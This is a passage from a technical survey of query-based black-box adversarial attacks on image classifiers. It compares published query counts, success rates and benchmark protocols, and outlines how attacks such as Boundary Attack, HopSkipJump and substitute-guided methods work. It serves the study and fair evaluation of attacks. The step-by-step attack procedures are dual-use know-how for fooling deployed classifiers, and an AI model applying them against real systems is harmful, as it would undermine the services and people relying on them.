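ZO-ADMM also produced smaller perturbations than NES, with an ℓ2 distortion of 3.5 compared with 4.8 and a largest change of 0.039 compared with 0.049. These figures come from an appendix table that gives the query counts as 1.6 × 10⁵ and 3.4 × 10⁵, ten times those in the main table. The success rates and leading digits match in the two tables, so the exponents are probably a typo.

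Zhao and colleagues compared AutoZOOM with ZO-ADMM in a separate test on 500 images. They counted the queries each attack needed to reach the same level of ℓ2 distortion, but did not give that level for ImageNet. AutoZOOM averaged 43,547 queries with a 98.3% success rate, and ZO-ADMM averaged 16,390 with a 99% success rate.

ZO-ADMM's count here is only 2% higher than its count to first success in the main test, which suggests that its first successes were already close to the required distortion. AutoZOOM, however, needed more queries after its first successes. If the required length was about 3.5 and those first successes had a length of about 6, as in its original test, it used the extra queries to shrink its perturbations by about 40%.

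The stopping rule can therefore change which attack needs fewer queries. In the papers that introduced them, AutoZOOM took a mean of 13,525 queries to reach its first success, 16% fewer than ZO-ADMM's 16,058, but at the matched distortion it needs 2.7 times as many as ZO-ADMM. Matching the distortion is a sensible way to compare two attacks that both try to keep it small, but the result depends on the level chosen. Tu and colleagues also measured AutoZOOM at a fixed distortion of 0.0002 per pixel, where it needed only 14,915 queries. By the conversion above, that distortion is a length of 7.3, and most of AutoZOOM's first successes were probably already within it.

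### The same attack in different papers

The next table collects the counts for each attack that appears in more than one of these targeted tests.

| Attack | Test by | Success rate | Queries | What the count measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM | Tu and colleagues | 100% | 13,525 | Mean to first success |
| AutoZOOM | Alzantot and colleagues | Not given | 13,099 | Median to first success |
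| AutoZOOM | Zhao and colleagues | 98.3% | 43,547 | Mean to a matched ℓ2 distortion |
| AutoZOOM | Ru and colleagues | 60% | 19,451 | Queries to reach 60%, with an ℓ∞ filter |
| ZOO | Alzantot and colleagues | 18% | 2,611,456 | Median to first success |
| ZOO | Tu and colleagues | 76% | 2,226,405 | Mean to first success |
| ZOO | Zhao and colleagues | 78% | 2,110,000 | First success, apparently a mean |
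| NES | Ilyas and colleagues | 99.2% | 11,550 | Median to first success |
| NES | Alzantot and colleagues | Not given | 14,737 | Median to first success |
| NES | Zhao and colleagues | 98% | 34,128 | First success, apparently a mean |
| GenAttack | Alzantot and colleagues | 100% | 11,081 | Median to first success |
| GenAttack | Ru and colleagues | 60% | 4,711 | Queries to reach 60% |

Most of the disagreement over NES comes from the choice of average. The counts of 14,737 and 34,128 differ by a factor of 2.3, but the first is a median and the second is probably a mean. The first is 28% above the original median and the second is 38% above the original mean, so the two reruns agree fairly well and suggest that NES needs about a third more queries than originally reported.

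The choice of images may explain that remaining third. Ilyas and colleagues picked their 1,000 images at random, whereas the reruns used only images that the network classified correctly. Inception-v3 is often unsure about the 22% or so of images it gets wrong, and an attacker can probably change its prediction on those with fewer queries. The reruns may also have used different settings, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

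AutoZOOM's two lowest counts, a mean of 13,525 in its original test and a median of 13,099 in the GenAttack comparison, are close only by coincidence. If its counts are skewed to the right, like those of most attacks, the median in the original test must have been well below the mean. AutoZOOM would then have typically needed more queries in the GenAttack comparison, even though its perturbations were larger there. The choice of decoder has too little effect to matter here, because resizing and the autoencoder differed by only 5% in the original test.

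Differences in settings are a more plausible explanation. On the smaller datasets, Tu and colleagues tried three starting values of c, the weight on fooling the classifier. Raising it from 0.1 to 10 cut the autoencoder version's mean query count from 1,524 to 259 on CIFAR-10 and from 2,428 to 510 on MNIST. One setting can thus change the count by a factor of about five or six, more than the spread of AutoZOOM's counts on ImageNet.

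The same constant, c, could explain why ZOO succeeded on 18% of images in one test and 76% in another. Alzantot and colleagues, who reported the 18%, used the settings from ZOO's original ImageNet experiments, which kept c at 10. Tu and colleagues raised c on the same schedule for ZOO as for AutoZOOM. With a fixed c, an image that needs a larger value fails however many queries the attacker makes, while the schedule eventually reaches that value. Alzantot and colleagues set GenAttack's ℓ∞ bound to match the mean largest change in ZOO's successful perturbations, so ZOO's lower rate does not come from rejecting its successes for exceeding that bound.

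Tu and colleagues took all their images and targets from the same ten classes. This might have made the attacks easier, but the ZOO results give little sign of it, since Zhao and colleagues drew their targets from all 1,000 classes and found almost the same success rate and number of queries. The small sample of 50 images is a larger concern. If query counts are as skewed as those of NES, the standard error of a mean over 50 images is about a quarter of the mean, so AutoZOOM's mean of 13,525 queries could easily have been 10,000 or 17,000 with another sample.

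Two published query counts for ZOO differ by a factor of about 17, with no obvious explanation. For untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, Zhao and colleagues report 15,631 queries (about 61 steps) with 90% success, while Tu and colleagues report 271,628 queries (more than 1,000 steps) with 94%. The images differed, but that is unlikely to account for the gap. Other counts agree much more closely between papers. For untargeted Bandits-TD, Zhao and colleagues found 1,259 queries with 94% success, close to the 1,117 queries and 95.4% reported in the original Bandits-TD paper.

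GenAttack is the only attack that did much better in a rival group's test than in its original one. In the original test, it took 11,081 queries to fool half of the images. In Ru and colleagues' test, it had fooled 60% by 4,711 queries, so its median over all images was less than half as high. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, which probably came from the grid. Ru and colleagues ran GenAttack with the same two-stage resizing as their own attack, starting from 48 × 48 × 3 values, whereas GenAttack's released code uses 96 × 96 × 3, four times as many.

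That result and the overlap between the author lists both weaken the suspicion that researchers make their own attack look good by running rivals badly. Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh co-wrote the ZOO, AutoZOOM and GenAttack papers, and Pin-Yu Chen and Sijia Liu co-wrote the AutoZOOM and ZO-ADMM papers, so several of these comparisons involved people who had helped develop the rival attack.

Unequal tuning is a more serious problem. Ru and colleagues ran the rival attacks with their recommended settings, which suit budgets of tens of thousands of queries or more, whereas the Bayesian attack's settings suit a small budget. With 2,000 queries, GenAttack runs for about 400 generations, so its mutation rate has barely begun to fall, and AutoZOOM never raises c. Recommended settings are a reasonable choice for a rival attack only if the budget is close to the one they were designed for. Ilyas, Engstrom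 and Mądry avoided this problem by tuning NES as well as their own attack.

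## How the attacker's goal, access and allowed distortion change the count

Two well-tuned attacks can need very different numbers of queries because their tasks differ. The easiest way to measure the effect of each difference is to run the same attack twice, changing only that condition.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Zhao and colleagues ran three score-based attacks on Inception-v3 with both goals. Each cell gives the number of queries to the first success, followed by the success rate.

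| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 15,631; 90% | 2,110,000; 78% | 135 |
| NES | 4,785; 100% | 34,128; 98% | 7 |
| ZO-ADMM | 891; 98% | 16,058; 97% | 18 |

ZOO's ratio is the least reliable of the three, because its untargeted count is far below what Tu and colleagues found. Their counts for ZOO give a ratio of only 8.

Even without ZOO, the ratios vary too much to give a single conversion factor, partly because they depend on the set of classes. An untargeted attack only has to reach the nearest wrong class, meaning the one that requires the smallest perturbation, while a targeted attack has to reach one particular class, which may be far away. Adding classes tends to bring the nearest one closer but not the typical one.

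*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) tested a label-only attack on 20-layer ResNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have images of the same size but 10 and 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted attack reached a median ℓ2 distortion of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, and the targeted attack reached 0.41 after 5,000. On CIFAR-100, the untargeted attack reached 0.20 after 1,000 queries, while the targeted attack had only reached 0.29 after 20,000. To match the untargeted attack's distortion at 1,000 queries, the targeted attack therefore needed less than five times as many queries with 10 classes, but more than 20 times as many with 100.

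The ratio of targeted to untargeted queries also depends on how the attack searches. It is higher for attacks that rely on finding a random pattern that happens to work. On Inception-v3, the mean number of queries rises by a factor of 23 for Square Attack and 10 for Parsimonious when the goal becomes targeted. NES has a lower ratio because it moves in small steps whatever the goal and so relies less on luck.

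### Scores and labels

A label-only attack that starts from a misclassified image has already fooled the classifier, so its query count has to be the number of queries it needs to reach a chosen distortion. For ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues stop counting when the distortion matches that of ZOO's first successful image.

ZO-ADMM has a score-based version and a label-only version. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, the score-based version took 16,058 queries to reach its first success, while the label-only version took 1.52 million, or 95 times as many, to reach the chosen distortion. In untargeted attacks, the counts were 891 and 11,742, a factor of 13. Because the two versions used different stopping rules, these factors don't measure the effect of access to scores alone.

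Part of the increase comes from how ZO-ADMM estimates gradients. When the attacker sees only labels, the loss is either 1 or −1, so it usually has no slope to measure. ZO-ADMM smooths the loss by averaging it over ten noisy copies of each image. Each gradient estimate needs 21 loss values, so it takes 210 queries instead of 21.

Dividing the counts by these figures gives about 42 steps for untargeted attacks that use scores and 56 for those that use only labels. For targeted attacks, it gives about 765 and 7,200. The label-only attack therefore needs about a third more steps when any wrong class will do, but over nine times as many when it has to start from a photograph of the target class and remove nearly all trace of that photograph.

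The appendix of the ZO-ADMM paper has an apparent typo that inflates the score-based query counts but not the label-only count of 1.5 million. A reader who took both counts from the appendix would conclude that attacking with only labels takes about 9 times as many queries as attacking with scores, instead of 95 times.

Access to scores doesn't guarantee a lower query count. ZOO has access to every score and needed 2.11 million queries for a targeted attack. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed 1.89 million, and label-only ZO-ADMM also needed fewer than ZOO.

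### Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack for ImageNet networks. It starts from random noise in an untargeted attack, or from a photograph of the target class in a targeted one, and repeats two moves:

1. Take a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image, and query the result.
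2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong.

The attacker adjusts the length of the sideways steps so that about half of them keep the wrong label, the share expected if the boundary is nearly flat over that distance.

On ResNet-50, untargeted Boundary Attack took an average of 1.2 million queries over 20 images to converge, which means it ran until it could hardly shrink the perturbation any further. In the main test, the median squared change per pixel value was 0.0000001. That is a typical change of less than a tenth of one brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. Brendel and colleagues point out that an attacker who only wants an imperceptible change needs far fewer queries.

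Boundary Attack learns little from steps that restore the correct label, because it simply discards them. HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, uses those results to estimate a direction:

1. Use binary search between the current image and the original to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Add small random perturbations u₁ to u_B at that point and query each result. Let φⱼ be 1 if the label is still wrong (or still the target) and −1 otherwise. The estimated direction is Σ(φⱼ − φ̄)·uⱼ/(B − 1), where φ̄ is the average of the φⱼ.
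3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the result has a wrong label, then return to the binary search.

The attack uses 100 random perturbations in its first round and 100·√t in round t. For ℓ2 distortion on ResNet-50, each binary search takes about 26 queries, so only about five rounds fit into the first 1,000 queries. At a distance of 10 from the original image, the random perturbations change a typical pixel value by far less than a thousandth of a brightness step, so the attack as published needs a classifier that accepts unrounded pixel values.

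Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two attacks on ResNet-50 using 100 correctly classified images from ten classes. Each cell gives the median ℓ2 distortion, then the median largest change to a pixel value. The medians come from separate runs of HopSkipJump, each minimising one of these measures.

| Goal and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, Boundary Attack | 36.86; 0.262 | 31.95; 0.234 | 2.71; 0.030 |
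| Untargeted, HopSkipJump | 9.75; 0.057 | 2.30; 0.017 | 0.84; 0.007 |
| Targeted, Boundary Attack | 87.49; 0.615 | 82.91; 0.596 | 40.92; 0.326 |
| Targeted, HopSkipJump | 71.99; 0.329 | 38.79; 0.219 | 10.95; 0.091 |

Untargeted HopSkipJump needs between 1,000 and 5,000 queries to bring the distortion within an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 for half the images. The targeted version doesn't reach that point within 20,000 queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that starting from a photograph of the target class can work badly because the attack may settle in a poor local minimum.

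### Does Boundary Attack need 72 times as many queries as GenAttack?

Alzantot and colleagues write that Boundary Attack needs on average about 72 times as many queries as GenAttack to fool an undefended ImageNet model. They don't give the query counts or the conditions of the comparison. Zhang and Yu (2023) repeat the claim in *BO-DBA*, saying that GenAttack needs 1.3% as many queries as Boundary Attack.

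GenAttack's median was 11,081 queries, and 72 times that is about 798,000, a figure in neither original paper. Dividing the published 1.2 million queries by GenAttack's median gives a ratio of 108. The ratio would be 72 if GenAttack's mean were about 16,700, which is plausible for such skewed counts, but Alzantot and colleagues report only the median.

The 1.2 million figure would be a poor basis for the claim anyway. It comes from untargeted Boundary Attack runs on ResNet-50 that continued until they converged, whereas GenAttack's count comes from targeted attacks on Inception-v3 that stopped at the first success within a bound of 0.05. The comparison favours Boundary Attack because untargeted attacks are easier, but it also favours GenAttack because its runs stopped sooner.

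The test by Zhao and colleagues is a closer match. Targeted Boundary Attack on Inception-v3 took 2.2 million queries, 199 times GenAttack's median, and succeeded 85% of the time. Its largest change to a pixel value, 0.045, was similar to GenAttack's, but its perturbations had an ℓ2 length of 3.99, about half of GenAttack's estimated 7.9. Boundary Attack would have needed fewer queries if it had stopped at GenAttack's distortion.

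The HopSkipJump comparison shows only that targeted Boundary Attack needs more than 20,000 queries on ResNet-50, and 20,000 is about twice GenAttack's median. Boundary Attack clearly needs more queries than GenAttack, but the factor of 72 doesn't measure how many more.

### Turning labels into numbers

Newer label-only attacks often get a number from the labels by searching along a direction. For a direction θ, define

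g(θ) = the smallest r > 0 for which x₀ + rθ has a wrong label.

Binary search finds g(θ) to within a thousandth of the starting range in about ten queries. The attacker can then look for the direction with the smallest g(θ), much as a score-based attacker looks for a better score.

BO-DBA models g with a Gaussian process. Zhang and Yu compared it with score-based Bayesian attacks that generate perturbations in the same way, limiting each attack to 300 queries and an ℓ∞ distortion of 16/255. With Perlin noise, which has only three values to vary in this test, BO-DBA succeeded on 84% of images and the score-based attack on 89%. With a 48-value grid, the rates were 29% and 51%. Zhang and Yu say the gap is larger with the grid because BO-DBA uses so many queries to measure distances that it tests too few directions to model 48 dimensions.

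The BO-DBA paper also states that BO-DBA converges within 200 queries, while other label-only attacks need over 15,000 to reach the same distortion. It tests those attacks only up to 1,000 queries and relies on the HopSkipJump paper for the 15,000 figure. That figure looks too high, because HopSkipJump's published median ℓ2 distortion on ResNet-50 was already down to 2.30 after 5,000 queries, while BO-DBA's median was at least 4.88 after 300.

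Shukla and colleagues' label-only version of Bayes-Attack, in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, gives every failed query a score of −1 instead of measuring distances. The Gaussian process can therefore do little more than steer the search away from perturbations already tried. On Inception-v3, with a distortion bound of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 44.3% of images within 1,000 queries. Their score-based version succeeded on 81.6% within 200.

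*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) saves queries by comparing directions without measuring either distance exactly. The attack starts with a perturbation that turns the whole image white, then creates two new directions by flipping the signs of different blocks. It tests both directions at the same strength r. If only one fools the classifier, that direction has the smaller g, and the attacker keeps it together with r. If both succeed, the attacker lowers r and tries again. If both fail, the attacker raises r, unless this was the first strength tested, in which case the attacker keeps the previous best direction.

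A strength near the median of the likely distances separates the two directions about half the time, so comparing a pair takes four queries on average (two attempts of two queries each). In practice, ADBA-md, the version that estimates this median, used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per pair.

ADBA-md stops when the perturbation's strength falls within the ℓ∞ bound, so its query count is directly comparable to a score-based attack's. The table compares it with the earlier results for Square Attack, which had the same bound of 0.05 and budget of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries.

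| Network | ADBA-md, labels only | Square Attack, scores |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.8%; 377 / 148 | 99.7%; 197 / 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.5%; 686 / 273 | 100%; 73 / 11 |

Another table in the ADBA paper gives a mean of 418 queries for Inception-v3. The images differ, but having only labels seems to increase the query count much less here than it did for ZO-ADMM. On Inception-v3, ADBA-md has a lower mean than Bandits-TD and Parsimonious, which used full scores. These are untargeted attacks with a fairly loose distortion bound, so the result is weak evidence about targeted ones.

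In the same test, HopSkipJump averaged 734 queries on Inception-v3 but succeeded on only 21.9% of images. On ResNet-50 it succeeded on 12.7%, although in its original test more than half the images were within the bound after 5,000 queries. Wang and colleagues may have run the version that minimises ℓ2 distortion, which doesn't control the largest change to any pixel.

Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, don't report queries to success at all. They give each untargeted attack 30,000 queries and add up its ℓ2 distortion over the whole run. Their own attack, DACES, evolves a population of 23 with covariance matrix adaptation. It saves queries by classifying only the candidate closest to the original at first, then about six, and all 23 only near the boundary. CGBA, one of its rivals, searches along a semicircle between the original and a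 misclassified image. Dividing the published totals by 30,000 gives the average distortion during the attack:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| HopSkipJump | 4.1 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| CGBA | 12.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The best attack depends on the network and on the number of queries allowed. On ResNet-50, a fourth method called Triangle Attack works best up to about 3,000 queries, and DACES works best after that. In Duwe and colleagues' tests, DACES took 25 seconds to run and CGBA, the next fastest attack they ran on a graphics processor, took 75.

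### Norms and limits

An ℓ∞ bound and an ℓ2 penalty tend to produce different perturbations, and only the bound rules out a very large change in one place, such as AutoZOOM's change of 0.75.

If the loss is linear with slopes gᵢ, the best perturbation within an ℓ∞ bound ε raises it by ε·Σ|gᵢ|, and the best one of length r raises it by r·√(Σgᵢ²). The two are equal when

r = ε · Σ|gᵢ| / √(Σgᵢ²).

On Inception-v3, an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 0.05 is as strict as an ℓ2 limit r, which can be anywhere from 0.05, if only one pixel value has a nonzero slope, to 25.9, if all the slopes are equally steep. If the slopes are normally distributed, r is 20.7, and the common ℓ2 limit of 5 is as strict as an ℓ∞ bound of only 0.012. This may be why Square Attack needs an average of 197 queries on Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05 and 1,100 with an ℓ2 limit of 5.

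Changing the distortion limit within one norm also has a large effect, but averaging only over successful attacks can hide it completely. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* gives results for the label-only Bayesian attack on ResNet-50 at three ℓ2 limits, with a budget of 1,000 queries. The last column is the total number of queries, including those from failed attacks, divided by the number of successes.

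| ℓ2 limit | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.1% | 64 | 4,040 |
| 10 | 37.2% | 64 | 1,760 |
| 20 | 66.7% | 55 | 555 |

At a distortion limit of 5, the attacker needs more than seven times as many queries per fooled image as at 20, counting queries spent on failed attempts. The mean over successes alone hardly changes. Sign-OPT, another label-only attack, shows the same pattern. Its success rate rises from 13.7% to 43.5% as the limit increases, while its mean stays between 843 and 858 queries.

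Attacks that keep shrinking the perturbation give a query count for each distortion limit they reach. In HopSkipJump's untargeted ℓ2 results, halving the median distortion takes 2.2 to 2.6 times as many queries. Score-based attacks can be even more sensitive to the distortion limit. Square Attack's median query count on Inception-v3 rose 16-fold when its ℓ∞ bound was reduced to about a third of its original size.

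### Should prior knowledge count as free?

An attacker who trains autoencoders or substitute models without querying the target can use them to lower the number of queries. There is a good argument for leaving these models out of the count, because work on the attacker's own computer doesn't raise the price of the queries or the risk of detection. The attacker can also reuse a trained model on any number of images. For ImageNet, trained classifiers are easy to download, so a substitute may take almost no effort to obtain.

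The argument is weaker outside ImageNet, where a suitable substitute may not exist. Brendel and colleagues attacked commercial models that recognise more than 500 brands and more than 10,000 celebrities. An attacker would have to collect suitable photographs and labels to build a substitute for either. In standard ImageNet experiments, the substitute is usually trained on the same photographs and classes as the target, which probably makes it more useful than it would be against a private service.

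Adversarial examples made on a substitute can also fail to fool the target. When Zhao and colleagues transferred targeted examples from their own substitutes, 30.6% of attacks succeeded on MNIST and 8.5% on CIFAR-10. They didn't try this on ImageNet because the substitute was difficult to train.

Some preparation does use the target. If an attacker has the target label N training images and then attacks m images with q queries each, the full cost per image is

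q + N/m.

With N = 50,000, preparation adds 50 queries per image for an attacker with 1,000 images, but 50,000 for an attacker with one. Per-image counts can also leave out queries used for tuning. ADBA-md uses a distribution that Wang and colleagues fitted to measured boundary distances, and measuring those distances takes queries. They report that the attack isn't sensitive to the accuracy of the fit, so an attacker could probably reuse their distribution.

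Offline work can't be measured in queries, so it makes sense to leave it out of the query count. But an attack that needs substitute models should be compared with others that have them. The choice of comparison matters little for AutoZOOM, whose autoencoder saved only 5% of its queries, but a great deal for TREMBA, whose learned space cut queries by about a factor of ten. The count should include every query to the target, whether the attacker makes it before or during the attack.

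### Conditions for a fair comparison

Attacks in the same comparison should share:

- **The classifier.** This includes its weights, its input size and whether it accepts unrounded pixel values, since HopSkipJump's tiny random perturbations would vanish in an ordinary image file.
- **The images and goals.** Each image should have the same target class for every attack. Label-only attacks should also start from the same photograph, as they did in Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's targeted tests.
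- **The access.** All 1,000 scores, the top few scores and the label alone are different tasks.
- **The norm and limit.** Every success has to meet the same limit. Attacks that minimise distortion need comparing at several limits, because their order can change.
- **The budget and tuning.** The budget should suit every attack's settings, and researchers should put similar effort into tuning each one.
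- **The outside help.** Training data, substitute models and photographs of the target class all count as help.

Researchers should report the success rate beside every query count and explain how the average treats failed attacks. They should count all queries to the target, including those used to find a starting image, locate the boundary, tune settings and label data for a substitute model. They should also run attacks that make random choices several times, as Duwe and colleagues did when they averaged DACES's results over ten random seeds.

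## Benchmarks that run many attacks under one protocol

A benchmark can meet most of these conditions at once because one group runs every attack on the same images, under the same limits, and counts queries the same way. That group still has to choose the settings for attacks other people designed, and those choices can change the ranking.

### Curves instead of single numbers

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 classifiers, mainly to compare defences. Of the eight ImageNet classifiers, only Inception-v3 was undefended. ZOO, NES, SPSA and NATTACK were the four attacks that used scores. SPSA works like NES, except that every entry of its random directions is +1 or −1. NATTACK learns a normal distribution around the image so that a random sample from the distribution is likely to fool the classifier.

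For each attack, Dong and colleagues drew two curves. One plots the success rate against the allowed distortion for a fixed number of queries, and the other plots the success rate against the number of queries for a fixed distortion. To draw the first curve for an attack that works within a distortion bound, they used binary search to find the smallest bound at which it succeeds on each image.

Their results for an undefended CIFAR-10 network show why one number isn't enough. The score-based attacks in the table could use up to 20,000 queries per image. BIM is a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps.

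| Attack | Accuracy left at ε = 8/255 | Median smallest ℓ∞ distortion |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 0.0% | 0.004 |
| SPSA | 0.0% | 0.003 |
| NATTACK | 0.0% | 0.002 |
| BIM, white-box | 0.0% | 0.002 |

All four attacks look equally strong at the usual bound for CIFAR-10, but the last column shows differences between them. To fool the network on half the images, NES needs a change of about one brightness step, while NATTACK and the white-box attack each need about half a step.

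Curves can also cross, so a comparison at a single point can miss a change in ranking. When Dong and colleagues ran white-box attacks on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, one network was more accurate at a bound of 0.05 and the other at 0.15. The ranking of attacks can also change as the query budget grows, as it did for Bandits-TD and Bayes-Attack.

The benchmark is a poor test of ZOO. Dong and colleagues updated one random pixel value at a time, whereas the original attack updates 128. At two queries per update, 20,000 queries would change at most 10,000 values, fewer than 4% of those in an Inception-v3 image. NES and SPSA used 100 directions per step, so the same budget allows them 100 steps.

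### What BlackboxBench runs

Zheng and colleagues report 14,950 evaluations in the latest version of BlackboxBench, each of one attack on one dataset against one network in one setting. Of these, 13,332 test transfer attacks, which make adversarial examples on substitute models without querying the target. The other 1,618 test 29 query-based attacks, of which 16 use scores (988 evaluations) and 13 use only labels (630).

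The protocol is stricter about distortion than the 2019 benchmark:

| | Dong and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ImageNet networks | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, ViT-B/16 |
| Images | 1,000 at random | 1,000, one from each class |
| ℓ∞ bound | 16/255, or 0.063 | 0.03 |
| ℓ2 limit | 16.4 on Inception-v3 | 3 |
| Query budget | 20,000 | 10,000 untargeted, 100,000 targeted |
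| Target class | Random | Ranked in the middle by the network |

Dong and colleagues divide the length of the perturbation by the square root of the number of pixel values and set the limit at √0.001, which converts to a length of 16.4. BlackboxBench's bound of 0.03 is tighter than the 0.05 used in most of the papers that introduced these attacks, so its query counts should be higher than the original ones.

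In targeted attacks, query counts should vary less between images when the target is the middle-ranked class than when it is chosen at random. A random target is sometimes the class the network ranks second and sometimes one it ranks near last.

For each attack, Zheng and colleagues calculate the success rate over only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, and the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks. The paper plots success rates and mean queries for ResNet-50, and an online leaderboard lists the exact figures for ResNet-50 and the other networks.

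They also tested whether 1,000 images are enough by repeating the evaluation on five random sets, each with one image per class. The success rates and mean query counts changed little, and the attacks kept their relative order. A simple bound explains part of this stability. If a result for one image lies between 0 and N, the standard deviation of the average over C images is at most

N / (2√C).

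The standard error of a 50% success rate is 1.6 percentage points over 1,000 images and 7.1 points over the 50 images used in some of the earlier comparisons. Results varied widely from image to image, even within one class.

### Which families are in it

An earlier description of BlackboxBench by SRIBD, a research institute in Shenzhen, listed seven score-based attacks. They were NES, ZO-signSGD, Bandits, Parsimonious (under the name ECO), SimBA, SignHunter and Square Attack. All seven are still there, along with nine others:

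| Group | Attacks | Best in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | SimBA, Parsimonious, Square Attack, PPBA, BABIES | Square Attack |
| Gradient estimation | NES, ZO-signSGD, Bandits, SignHunter, AdvFlow, NP-Attack | SignHunter |
| Queries plus substitute models | Subspace Attack, PRGF, BASES, CG-Attack, MCG | MCG |

The additions don't include ZOO, AutoZOOM, GenAttack or any attack that uses Bayesian optimisation. BlackboxBench has a "Bayesian Attack", but it is a transfer attack that builds a probability distribution over the weights of a substitute model and makes adversarial examples that fool many networks drawn from that distribution.

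The benchmark therefore can't show whether GenAttack needs fewer queries than AutoZOOM, or whether a Gaussian process is worth its computation when the budget is a few hundred queries. NES can't link BlackboxBench to the original comparisons, even though it appears in both, because its query count depends too much on the settings. Adding Bayes-Attack would be especially useful because BlackboxBench already plots success against queries, and Bayes-Attack should do best at the start of those curves.

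There is some evidence from label-only attacks that using an autoencoder makes little difference. QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA all follow the HopSkipJump procedure but estimate the boundary's direction in a smaller space. In BlackboxBench, QEBA uses low-frequency waves and the other two use an autoencoder. Zheng and colleagues found that the three reduced distortion at similar rates on ResNet-50. The choice of decoder also made little difference in AutoZOOM's results.

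A model trained on images can even be a disadvantage. AdvFlow, which replaces the Gaussian noise in NES with samples from a pretrained generative model, succeeded on most images in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 but needed many queries.

### How MCG uses substitute models

MCG, short for Meta Conditional Generator, had the best results of the sixteen score-based attacks on ResNet-50, in both targeted and untargeted attacks. It relies on a generator, a network that proposes perturbations for a given image. The attacker prepares it by meta-learning, which means training it on many attack tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The attack then has three parts:

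1. Fine-tune the generator to produce perturbations that lower an adversarial loss.
2. Fine-tune the substitute model on the current task and on information from earlier ones, so that it imitates the target more closely.
3. Attack the target with an existing query method, guided by the generator, and use the resulting adversarial examples to improve the substitute further.

If the attacker learns from earlier images, the queries made on those images also help with later ones, but the benchmark counts them only toward the earlier images. An attacker with a single photograph would have no such history and might need more queries than the published average. A fair report would show how the query count changes from the first image to the thousandth.

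PRGF performed almost as well as MCG using a simpler idea. It estimates the gradient from random directions, but biases them towards the gradient of a substitute model. Suppose the substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's. Measuring the slope in that direction captures 0.1² = 1% of the gradient's squared length. That is about 1,500 times as much as a random direction, which captures an average of 1/150,528 on ResNet-50, although the attacker still has to find the remaining 99% some other way.

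BASES reduces the search dimension further than any resizing rule, to the number of substitute models. The attacker makes each perturbation with a white-box attack on several substitute models at once, and uses the target's outputs only to adjust how much weight each one gets.

### What the help is worth

Square Attack, the best of the random searches and the natural comparison for MCG, needs no substitute model. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, MCG, PRGF, BASES and CG-Attack all reached high success rates with fewer queries than Square Attack. But nearly every method in the benchmark eventually succeeded on most images, so on this network a substitute model mainly reduces queries and does little to reduce failures.

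The advantage of attacks with substitutes may disappear when the distortion bound is very tight. Zheng and colleagues varied the bound from 1/255 to 32/255. At 1/255, MCG and Square Attack both succeeded on 31% of images, the highest rate of any attack, and Parsimonious succeeded on 27%. None of the four attacks with substitutes did better than Square Attack at that bound, which contradicts Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the four beat all the others at every bound.

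They also describe 2022 as a turning point, after which new attacks succeeded more often and needed fewer queries. Part of this jump comes from how they date the attacks. They cite a 2022 journal article for PRGF, but Dong and colleagues had already described the method in 2019, and Subspace Attack is also from 2019. Attacks were therefore already benefiting from combining queries with a substitute model about three years earlier than the timeline suggests.

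Results also depend on which substitute model the attacker has. P-BO, the Bayesian attack with a substitute, performed worse when it relied fully on a substitute that didn't resemble the target closely enough. In the BlackboxBench settings table, the entry for MCG's substitute model is blank, so it is hard to know how much of its lead MCG would keep with a less suitable one.

### Settings can change the ranking

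Zheng and colleagues say they used each original paper's recommended settings where available. But their table lists different settings for several attacks, and most of the score-based attacks have the same settings for ImageNet as for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

Parsimonious is the clearest case. Moon and colleagues start with blocks of 32 × 32 pixels on ImageNet, which divide the 256 × 256 perturbation into 192 blocks. The BlackboxBench table gives a block size of 4, which would make 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 blocks, so measuring each block once would exceed the untargeted budget of 10,000 queries. If the ImageNet runs used this setting, they skipped the coarse first stage that makes the attack efficient.

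A smaller problem is that the table lists an initial patch size of 5% of the image for Square Attack in every setting, while Andriushchenko and colleagues used 1% for targeted attacks on ImageNet. The larger starting patches may widen MCG's lead in targeted attacks.

The low success rate of NES in BlackboxBench probably also reflects the settings or the implementation more than any limit of gradient estimation. NES was the only score-based attack that didn't reach a 100% success rate at the loosest bound, 32/255, where it reached 79%. That bound is 2.5 times 0.05, at which even scattered changes to random pixels fooled ResNet-50 on every image in the Square Attack ablation. BlackboxBench gives NES 15 random directions per step, compared with 25 in the original attack.

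The main result stands despite these problems. Square Attack also beat SignHunter and Parsimonious in its designers' own tests, and the advantage of a good substitute fits the results of TREMBA and P-BO. But the sizes of the gaps in BlackboxBench are less certain than its many evaluations might suggest, because testing more images doesn't correct an unsuitable setting.

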